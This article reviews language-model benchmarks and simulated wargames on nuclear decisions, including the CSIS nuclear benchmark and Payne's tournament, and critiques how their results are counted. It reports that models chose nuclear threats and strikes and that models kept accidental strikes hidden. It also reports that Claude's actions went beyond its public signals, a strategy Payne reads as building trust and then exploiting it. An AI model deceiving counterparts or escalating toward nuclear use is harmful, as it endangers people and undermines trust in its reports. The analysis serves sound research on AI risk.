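Someone who initially thought a 1 per cent model and a 3 per cent model equally likely to be right should now give the 1 per cent model a probability of 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.54), or about 60 per cent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take 147 crises without nuclear use, 127 more than the 20 counted from 1945 to 2001. At the rate of those years, another 127 would take about 350 years. Later confrontations, such as the one between India and Pakistan in 2025, add to the count, but even 40 crises would favour the 1 per cent model by only slightly more than two to one.

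Counting the same crisis more than once can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kroenig's statistical analysis has 52 rows because each crisis is entered from each side and some crises involved several nuclear powers. That suits a study of who wins. But someone who treated the rows as 52 independent crises that ended without nuclear war would favour the 1 per cent model by almost three to one, when the 20 actual crises support only one and a half to one. Even those 20 are not really independent, since leaders after 1962 had learned from the Cuban missile crisis.

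The Brier score does not help either. Over these 20 crises, the 1 per cent model scores 0.0001, the 3 per cent model scores 0.0009, and a model that gives nuclear use zero probability gets a perfect score of 0. Tournaments could also reward the wrong habits. Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is good advice for most questions, but Sherman Kent's analysts reasoned the same way about Cuba. Some of the best bot makers also set a minimum probability for their forecasts, because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. A bot with a 1 per cent minimum would give the same forecast whether the chance of a nuclear strike this week was 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

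Simulations can help make up for the shortage of real cases. Researchers can replay a strategy game such as Freeciv from the same position many times, count how often a rare event happens, and compare the result with a model's estimate. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made smaller errors than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on events of moderate probability (0.108 against 0.173), but Sonnet made smaller errors on very likely or very unlikely events (0.151 against 0.393). A good score on everyday questions is therefore poor evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Results from a game also can't show whether that skill carries over to real governments.

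Forecasters can also break the path to nuclear use into steps and test those that have happened more often. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a crisis leads to conventional fighting, and a 20 per cent chance that the fighting then reaches bases with nuclear roles. Forecasters can test the first figure against many past crises and the second against a handful, including that of May 2025. Together the figures imply a 6 per cent chance that a crisis leads to attacks on such bases. The last step is for a government whose bases are under attack to use a nuclear weapon. If the chance of that is 2 per cent, the risk for the whole crisis is about 0.1 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent, the risk is 3 per cent. The historical record cannot show which is closer. An official deciding whether to open a hotline before the fighting starts can still use the 30 per cent figure.

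## Tests that put nuclear-policy questions to language models

Researchers can put the same imaginary nuclear crisis to a language model as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun a real one to see how often it ends in an attack. In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, collected about 380,000 answers to nuclear-policy questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) describe the test, which first appeared in August and was revised by them in November.

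The two organisations had already tested language models on broader diplomatic questions in CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The models' recommendations differed widely and depended partly on which country they were advising. The newer test was meant to show whether this was also true of nuclear questions, and whether a model would give the same answer if asked the same question twice.

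### From scenario to score

The benchmark has 151 scenarios in four domains. Software turns each scenario into many prompts by filling in different country names and adding extra sentences.

| Domain | Scenarios | Prompts | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | 5,916 | No escalation; threat or use of conventional force; threat or use of nuclear force |
| Arms control | 25 | 1,341 | Cooperate; do not cooperate |
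| Non-proliferation | 25 | 1,404 | No, middle or high intervention against another state's nuclear programme |
| Proliferation | 25 | 853 | Pursue non-proliferation; pursue proliferation |

Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, which have no correct answers. They drew on academic research and on the same records of crises and disputes that statistical forecasters use, but removed the details that would identify a particular case. A model therefore can't answer by recalling how the crisis ended, as it could with the Cuban missile crisis.

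An invented scenario shows how the scoring works. Actor A is losing a conventional war to Actor B, whose air strikes have begun to hit radars that would also warn A of a nuclear attack. The software fills in the names, such as Pakistan for A and India for B, and produces three versions. The first contains only the scenario. Each of the other two adds a sentence saying that Pakistan's survival is at stake and a sentence raising either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike, such as "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike."

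The software then lists the five options in random order and prompts the model for a short rationale and the letter of its choice. If the model answers B, and B is the nuclear threat in that run, the software records a nuclear threat. It sends the same prompt four more times, reshuffling the options each time. The nuclear-option rate is the share of answers that choose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use, so a model that chooses a nuclear threat twice and a conventional threat three times has a rate of 40 per cent for that prompt.

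Jensen and colleagues calculated each model's overall rate by pooling its answers within each scenario, then averaging the 76 escalation scenarios with equal weight. Without equal weighting, the scenarios with two countries would have dominated the result, because there are many more possible pairs of countries than single countries.

Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each of the 9,514 prompts five times. Several of the developers have since released newer models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, still gives results for only those eight.

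### Choices in a crisis

The table gives each model's main results as percentages. The last column comes from the arms-control scenarios and the others from the escalation scenarios.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use only | All five runs identical | Did not cooperate on arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 8.3 | 0.65 | 49 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 9.7 | 0.74 | 36 | 48 |
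| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 9.9 | 0 | 47 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 13.2 | 1.93 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 15.1 | Under 0.01 | 47 | 44 |
| Qwen3 | 45 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 37 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 20.3 | 0.75 | 25 | 53 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 22.9 | 0.98 | 31 | 72 |

Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude did so in none of its 29,580. By contrast, Common Dreams reports that nuclear use was "near-universal" when Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play whole crises against one another.

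The nuclear-option rates therefore consist almost entirely of threats. This makes them less alarming, because deterrence depends on threats and nuclear-armed governments make them in peacetime. GLM has the highest combined rate, but Gemini chose nuclear use about twice as often as GLM. Gemini also avoided escalation more often than any other model, so a single average would hide both tendencies.

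The differences between models are probably real. Jensen and colleagues took each pair of models, randomly swapped their answers within each scenario 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled answers differed as much as the real ones. On the escalation questions, 27 of the 28 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. But the benchmark has no human baseline, so it can't show whether 8 per cent is too low or 23 per cent is too high.

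The models agreed far more on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. Three of them never recommended it, and GLM, which recommended it most often, did so only 1 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the wording of the two options, "Pursue non-proliferation" and "Pursue proliferation", makes the respectable answer obvious. When asked how strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme, most models preferred the middle option. The share of high-intervention choices ranged from 1 per cent for Claude to 9 per cent for DeepSeek.

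### Five answers to the same question

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. That figure alone is compatible with fairly consistent answers, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would produce five identical answers on about 44 per cent of them (0.85⁵). But at least four of that model's five runs would agree on about 84 per cent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. On the other third, no answer appeared more than three times in five runs. The models were therefore much more consistent on some prompts than on others.

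On 11 per cent of prompts, a model chose no escalation in at least one run and a nuclear option in another. For DeepSeek the figure was 23 per cent. An official who asked DeepSeek only once would see one recommendation and its rationale, with no sign that the next run might recommend the opposite.

The design encouraged some of this variation. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a "temperature" of 1, a setting at which a model picks among possible answers according to the probabilities it gives them. A lower temperature would have produced more repetition, but a model almost evenly split between restraint and a nuclear threat would still be split, without the user seeing it.

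The order of the options also mattered. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the order was fixed and the models could reply only with a letter. Llama was the most consistent of the seven models tested, scoring 0.96 for agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect. The revised version shuffled the options and also asked for a rationale. Llama then gave the same answer all five times to only 36 per cent of escalation prompts, and just two of the eight models did worse. Shuffling may not explain the whole change, because the models also had to give a rationale, but some of Llama's apparent consistency probably came from repeatedly picking the same letter.

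Models also give inconsistent answers when they respond in free form rather than by multiple choice. In military crisis simulations, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording the prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

An official who wants a recommendation could ask the model many times and take the most common answer. That would give a more stable result, but a majority among runs is not like a majority among five advisers, because every run has the same blind spots.

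### Changing the country

Earlier nuclear tests used invented countries, but Jensen and colleagues used real ones. They made each of the nine nuclear-armed states the "acting state", the one the model advises, in otherwise identical scenarios. The table shows percentages averaged across all eight models.

| Acting state | Nuclear threat or use | Did not cooperate on arms control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6 | 60.0 |
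| India | 11.2 | 74.2 |
| Israel | 11.2 | 81.4 |
| China | 12.3 | 62.9 |
| United Kingdom | 13.8 | 58.6 |
| France | 16.8 | 64.6 |
| Russia | 16.9 | 64.7 |
| Pakistan | 19.9 | 74.9 |
| North Korea | 31.1 | 82.0 |

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. GLM, for example, chose them in 55 per cent of its answers for North Korea and 13 per cent of those for the United States. The eighth model, Claude, chose them most often for Pakistan, in 16 per cent of its answers. All four Chinese models chose nuclear options more often when advising China than when advising the United States.

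A model that ignored the name would be a poor guide to North Korea, so this isn't necessarily bias. North Korea's conventional forces are much weaker than those of the United States, so its leaders have fewer ways to respond short of a nuclear threat. But the prompt asks what the country *should* do, and a model may answer with what it expects the country *would* do. It might correctly predict that North Korea would make a nuclear threat, even if that would be terrible advice to its leader. Jensen and colleagues accept that the differences may be strategically appropriate and that their design can't determine whether they are.

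The situation affected the models' answers more than the country did. For the earlier version, the researchers trained a program to pick out the prompts to which a model usually gave a nuclear answer. Using only the scenario and the added sentences, the program ranked a nuclear case above a non-nuclear one 90 per cent of the time. Using only information about the countries, it did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The most useful clues included threats to a state's ability to retaliate and threats to its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Strategists worry about the same threats, so the models were not answering at random.

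A small experiment with newer models gives a better reason to suspect bias. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), models led a fictional country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The only way to prevent this was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Despite the paper's title, this scenario did not involve nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, 13 when they were French and none when they were American. It also struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the two countries were swapped in the same prompt.

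Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, and differences in military strength are a poor explanation when the number of lives on each side is the same. But this is only one scenario in one wording. Fitoussi also found a weaker pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5 and none in Claude Opus 5.5. If models of the same generation from the same developer differ this much, we can't assume that results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply to its successors.

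### Changing the words and the language

Adding the sentences about national survival and a strategic strike raised the nuclear-option rate significantly for three models. DeepSeek's rose from 15.8 to 24.0 per cent, GPT's from 12.8 to 17.0 and GLM's from 20.9 to 25.0. With the tactical version, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly. Scale AI notes that these effects are smaller than the 21-point gap between North Korea and the United States.

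This test changed the facts as well as the wording, so it didn't measure framing alone. A sensible adviser might well recommend different things to a country whose survival is at stake and to one that is losing a border skirmish. The sentence about officials who favour a strike is closer to pure pressure, since it shows only that somebody holds an opinion. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the benchmark can't show which of them changed the models' answers.

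The effect also differed between versions of the test. In the earlier version, the same kind of wording raised Gemini's rate by 16 points and lowered the rates of GPT, ERNIE and Llama. In the revised version, it had no measurable effect on Gemini and did not significantly lower any model's rate. The cause is unclear because the revision changed several things at once, but a procurement officer relying only on the first results would have worried about the wrong models.

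Changing the language of a prompt comes closer to a real framing test, because a translation can keep the facts the same. In work summarised by Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. The countries were invented, so the difference did not come from attitudes to real governments. One possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains more about Hiroshima and Nagasaki and less about strategy, but the result alone doesn't establish this. Officials in Tokyo and Washington could get different advice from the same model about the same crisis, and each side might mistake its answer for an independent opinion.

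### Arms control: cooperate or refuse

In the arms-control scenarios, models had to say whether a country should cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM advised against cooperating in 72 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 69 per cent. The other models ranged from 41 per cent (ERNIE) to 54 per cent (Claude). With only 25 scenarios, many of these differences could be due to chance, and 10 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly.

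Refusal was more common for nuclear-armed states than these overall figures suggest, because some scenarios made a state without nuclear weapons the decision-maker. The refusal rate for the United States ranged from 43 per cent with ERNIE to 86 per cent with Gemini, for Russia from 45 per cent with ERNIE to 95 per cent with GLM, and for China from 48 per cent with Llama to 92 per cent with GLM. An official asking about Putin's offer might therefore have got a different answer from a different model.

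The figures for states without nuclear weapons were mostly lower: 18 per cent for South Africa, 28 for Brazil, 30 for Germany, 32 for Japan, 43 for Iran and 51 for Ukraine. All eight models refused every time for South Korea, which probably has more to do with the few scenarios in which it could appear than with the country itself. For the same reason, the other figures are not directly comparable with those for nuclear powers.

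Models that chose no escalation more often in a crisis were not much more likely to cooperate on arms control. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation but the second most likely to refuse arms control, while GPT was among the least likely to choose no escalation and the second most likely to cooperate. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two rates is only about 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models that avoided nuclear options more often did tend to cooperate more, with a rank correlation of about 0.57, but chance could easily produce a figure that high with so few models. A government that tested a model only on escalation would learn little about the model's advice on a treaty.

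The order of the options affected these answers even more than those about escalation. Because the options were shuffled, a model that ignored their order would pick the second one half the time. Llama picked it 65 per cent of the time, Qwen 63 and GPT 62, while Gemini and GLM showed no clear preference. Llama would produce its figure if it chose on the merits in 70 per cent of cases and automatically took the second option in the rest. With shuffling, a preference for the second option favours neither answer, but it pulls the result towards 50 per cent, so a score near 50 per cent can mean either a balanced view or no view.

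In the earlier version, "Cooperate" was always the second option. Llama chose it 64 per cent of the time and GPT 61 per cent, which made them look like the two most cooperative models. When the options were shuffled, Llama cooperated 52 per cent of the time and GPT 56 per cent. Position alone does not explain the results, because ERNIE also tends to pick the second option but became more cooperative after the change.

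Every arms-control prompt also included a sentence giving the opinion of local officials. The refusal rates therefore describe what models recommend when the prompt includes that opinion, and these data can't show what they would recommend without it.

### Why yes or no is the wrong question

Jensen and colleagues checked whether the fixed options left out answers the models would have preferred. They took one prompt from each of 17 scenarios, added "None of the above", and asked any model that chose it to describe what it would do instead. Models chose the new option in 12 of 64 answers to questions about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

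The sample is small, drawn from three arms-control scenarios, and letting models reject both options may encourage them to hedge. But more than half the answers rejected both options, all in the same way, which makes the refusal rates very hard to interpret. Suppose one model would sign a warhead limit if inspectors could visit the bases, and another would reject any limit, whatever the terms. If the scenario doesn't mention inspectors, both may answer "do not cooperate". A third model that would sign without asking about inspection scores as the most cooperative of the three, although it may be the worst negotiator.

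Even the people who wrote the scenarios had trouble matching such answers to the original options. Two of them independently coded all 40 "None of the above" answers, including those from the other domains, by choosing the closest listed option or deciding that none was close. They disagreed on a quarter of the answers.

Real governments also give conditional answers. Lavrov made Russian restraint conditional on American restraint, Shen Jian wanted Russia and the United States to cut first, and DiNanno's objection to New START might not apply to a treaty that covered tactical weapons. A yes-or-no test would record Shen's and DiNanno's positions as refusals and could not record Lavrov's.

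A negotiator's skill lies largely in judging which conditions to insist on, which to trade away, and which the other side could accept. To test whether a model can do this, researchers would have to let it propose terms and then see how another party responds.

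## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have let language models play whole crises against one another, which tests how they respond to the other side's moves in a way that single questions cannot. The results look far more alarming than those of the CSIS benchmark, where every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. In the best-known experiment, at least one side reached "tactical use" of nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The models' behaviour explains some of that gap, but a good deal of it comes from the rules of the game and the way the designer counted results.

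### Eight countries over 14 days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put one language model in charge of eight countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from opening peace talks to launching a nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the consequences, and the countries received this summary before their next moves. The team tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack.

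All five models escalated, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The scoring gave −2 to a peaceful step such as opening talks and 60 to a nuclear attack, so thirty peaceful steps offset one attack. GPT-4-Base escalated most. OpenAI had not trained this raw version of GPT-4 on human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. These models are long out of date, but other researchers have reused the design.

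### Payne's tournament

In February 2026 Payne published *AI Arms and Influence*, an experiment in which pairs of language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries, Alpha and Beta, resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads, 140 divisions and a leader known for dramatic gestures.

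Each turn, each model reflected on the situation, including how credible its opponent was, and then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen. In one game, for example, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but only continued a conventional offensive.

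The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only descriptions of the options, but each option also had a number used for scoring, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. After each turn, the software moved territory towards the side that had chosen the option with the higher number, and it moved more territory when the gap was bigger. A side won outright when its lead reached five points.

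Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just an announcement, the software might raise the action by one to three steps. The chance of this rose from 5 to 15 per cent with the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. There were 46 accidents, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. Opponents generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

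The table gives the main results. The win–loss columns leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Actions that matched signals | Games in which it reached "tactical use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% | 79% |

Claude usually did what it had signalled when it acted at a low level of aggression, but at a middle level it went beyond its signal 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Sorting the moves by how aggressive they were exaggerates the pattern, though, because more of the possible signals fall below an aggressive move than below a mild one.

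### What counts as nuclear use

Press reports have confused nuclear threats with nuclear use. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concerns signals, but Payne says in the same press release that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. In the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached "tactical use" in 95 per cent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements and threats.

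Payne's own category has a similar problem. It includes every option numbered 450 or higher, and in two of those nobody fires a weapon.

| Number | Option | Does anyone fire? | Counted as "tactical use"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | Threaten the enemy's forces | No | No |
| 450 | Tactical strike on a military target | Yes | Yes |
| 575 | Attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | Yes | Yes |
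| 725 | Several tactical strikes | Yes | Yes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities | No | Yes |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning | No | Yes |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes | Yes |

Payne writes that three times in the tournament a side made one of these strategic threats without the full effects of nuclear war. If those were three separate games in which nobody fired a weapon, the number of games with real nuclear use would fall from 20 of 21 to 17 of 21 (81 per cent).

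The results include accidental strikes, so GPT-5.2 is recorded as reaching all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games, although it never chose it. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000. An accident can also turn a threat into a strike. A model that chose option 350 five times, with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each time, would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one unintended strike (1 − 0.9⁵). A critique called *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's accidents could only escalate a crisis. Real accidents can also prevent escalation, for example when a unit never receives its order to fire.

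Payne does not report how many of the 20 games reached 450 only by accident. The code and full results are public, so another researcher could count them. This would be worthwhile because the paper's figures don't always agree. For example, it gives both 8 and 12 as the number of games in which a side came back from well behind to win.

The finding that opponents rarely backed down after a nuclear move needs a similar qualification. After a model reached 450 or higher, its opponent de-escalated on 4 of 28 occasions, or 14 per cent, although the main text gives 18 per cent. The 28 exclude nuclear moves that ended the game, because there was no next turn on which to observe a response, and some of those moves won the game outright.

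### Rules that rewarded escalation

As in the RAND mathematicians' Cold War Game, the rules gave players good reasons to escalate. The side with the higher number won territory, territory decided the winner, and destroyed cities did not count against a side. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but that mattered less when one more large gap between the two sides' numbers could end the game.

The rule for strategic threats had the same effect. A threat to cities counted as 850 if either side had already reached "tactical use" and as 350 otherwise. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the other side's cities, while its opponent made only an ordinary nuclear threat. The difference of 500 between the two moves reversed its deficit and won it the game immediately. If neither side had already reached "tactical use", both moves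 would have counted as 350 and neither side would have gained anything.

The same rules may help explain Payne's finding that no model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. In about 650 decisions, the models never picked any of the eight options that Payne classes as de-escalation, which range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The closest option they chose was "Return to Start Line", which they picked 45 times. Payne counts this as the status quo, but it meant sending all forces back to their positions before the crisis, which many diplomats would call a withdrawal. A model lost territory when it chose a lower number than its opponent, and no victory condition rewarded a settlement. The models were also told in the scenarios that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. Even so, it is striking that no losing side proposed a ceasefire, which one of the eight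 unused options allowed.

Payne's prompt may also have encouraged nuclear use more directly. A comment in nick238's forum thread *Shall we play a game?* relays a complaint that the prompt described nuclear options as possibly "important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". This is weak evidence, but readers can check the claim against the published code.

### One decision and thirty-one

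Even if all 20 games had included a deliberate strike, the models would not necessarily have chosen nuclear weapons often. In Payne's simulation, both sides make a decision each turn, so the 329 turns contain 658 decisions, or about 31 per game. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). At 9 per cent, about 95 per cent of games would.

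In practice, one strike tends to provoke another, so strikes are concentrated in fewer games, and the same share of decisions produces a lower share of games with a strike than if decisions were independent. According to the critique of the accident rule, which uses one of Payne's charts, no model made more than 11 per cent of its moves at 450 or higher, including accidents.

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the CSIS benchmark, which allows a rough comparison. In the benchmark, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 15 per cent of its answers. At that rate, a model making about 20 decisions per game, as GPT-5.2 did in the tournament, would make at least one nuclear move in 96 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 actually did so in 93 per cent. Counting by game rather than by answer could therefore explain nearly all the difference in threats between the two studies.

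It can't explain the difference in nuclear use. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 0.01 per cent of its benchmark answers. At that rate, fewer than one in 500 games of 20 decisions would include it. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 64 per cent of games. Threats and accidents will account for some of those games, but much of the rest probably comes from the rules and from the pressure that builds when an opponent keeps advancing.

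### Deadlines and the last turn

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. Payne describes it as passive, because it signalled restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached "tactical use" in every one. Its highest move in a typical game rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to cities and the last warning before a strategic strike).

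In one of these games, a contest for mineral rights, the player holding more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical nuclear strike, and won. The game then ended, so its opponent, Claude, could not retaliate. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon just before a deadline would still have to deal with the consequences afterwards.

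Claude had predicted another conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had ordered nothing else for five turns. Claude was the best forecaster of the three models, and two-thirds of its predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move. But a model can be accurate on average by predicting that its opponent will keep doing the same thing, and still miss the turn that decides the crisis.

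Luck may also have improved GPT-5.2's record. The two accidents that caused all-out attacks both happened on the final turn of a deadline game against Gemini, and Payne describes Gemini as annihilated each time. If GPT-5.2 had lost those two games, its record in deadline games would have been four wins and four losses.

The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from that of the scenarios. The games without a deadline were about alliances and shifts in the balance of power. The games with a deadline included a plot to overthrow the player's government and a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, for which the prompt included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the higher stakes. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause. He also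 mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 faced the imminent attack without an enforced deadline and chose to de-escalate. This is the right comparison for isolating the deadline's effect, but Payne gives no figures for it.

A much simpler game provides cleaner evidence. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Chupilkin had two copies of a model choose in each round either to attack or to do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. The best result for a player was attacking while the other did nothing, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the other attacked. Each of four models played 20 games under each set of rules. When the players did not know how many rounds there would be, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be exactly ten, every game did.

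Game theory predicts this. In the tenth and final round, a player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because there is no future peace to lose. Both players can work this out, so restraint in the ninth round can't secure peace in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Chupilkin changed only what the players knew about the ending, so that knowledge must be the cause. But players in this game could choose only peace or attack, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.2's change was due to the deadline.

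### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' failure to de-escalate on their training texts, which they call "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and officials voice their doubts only in private meetings. Few strategists have written about how to accept a defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

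This fits the way the models reasoned in Payne's games, where Claude referred to credibility about nine times per game. But training texts can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 sometimes lost without firing and sometimes fired on the last turn, even though it had the same training in every game.

Changing one player's goal can affect whether AI players use nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute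 on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no set goals and no menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. In the third version, the players used nuclear weapons while apparently still writing their own moves, so a menu full of nuclear options is not necessary for nuclear use. The peaceful versions may also be less realistic, since governments rarely enter a crisis without wanting something.

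Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, because people tend to reward mild answers, and that a deadline can overcome this restraint. (Panda and Reddie attribute the opposite view to Payne, that the training makes models escalate.) GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, had high escalation scores in Rivera's simulations, which fits Payne's explanation. However, it had also not been trained to follow instructions, so some of its extreme moves may have been close to random. Claude and Gemini have had human-feedback training too, yet in games without a deadline they were much readier than GPT-5.2 to use nuclear weapons. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the cause. OpenAI could test the explanation by running the same game with GPT-5.2 before and after this training.

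*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) warns that escalation can even start with the model that decides what happens after each move. In Rivera's simulations, a language model wrote the daily summary. If it described a naval exercise as a blockade, even cautious countries would respond to a blockade. Payne avoided this by using a fixed formula, although the formula had its own bias towards escalation. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to guide policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use them only to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

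More than one of these causes could contribute. To separate them, a researcher would have to keep the model and the crisis the same, change only the goal, the menu or the deadline, and run each version many times. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios, an average of three games per scenario.

### Reducing escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) took Rivera's calm starting scenario and tested changes that an ordinary user could make. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

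| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice on how escalation happens | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs. The version with the de-escalation instruction had none. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the instruction helps, because several of the six actions could have come from a single run.

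Lowering the temperature makes a model's rare choices rarer. Suppose a model gives restraint a 98 per cent chance and a nuclear strike 2 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares both numbers and rescales them, so the chance of a strike becomes 0.02² / (0.98² + 0.02²), or about 0.04 per cent. Over 31 decisions, the chance of at least one strike falls from 47 per cent to about 1 per cent. This is a simplification, because real models choose word by word. A lower temperature also makes the model's most likely choice more likely, so it would not have stopped GPT-5.2's strike on the last turn of the mineral contest if that was its most likely choice.

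Communication may help too. When Chupilkin let the players send each other public messages, the share of games that ended in an attack fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. In both versions almost all the attacks came in the first round, before either player could have read a message, so the prospect of talking seems to have mattered more than the messages themselves. Players in Payne's tournament could also communicate, through signals and public statements, but there was little sign of a similar benefit. Conditional threats, for example, led to de-escalation only 27 per cent of the time.

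The de-escalation instruction probably worked best in Elbaum and Panter's experiment because the models did roughly what their instructions suggested, which is probably also why Red used nuclear weapons in League and Dawson's. A lower score does not necessarily mean better play. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a government that gave in to every demand would do very well. GPT-5.2's losses in games without a deadline show that a restrained player can lose to an opponent that exploits its restraint.

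An official who wants advice might reasonably accept that drawback and add the instruction. Adding it would be a mistake when using a model to predict an adversary, because it would make the simulated adversary more peaceful without changing the real one.

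## Comparisons of language models with human players and past leaders

Anyone who uses a language model to stand in for an adversary needs to know how closely its choices resemble people's. Researchers have studied this by giving people and models the same game and by having models replay historical wars and crises.

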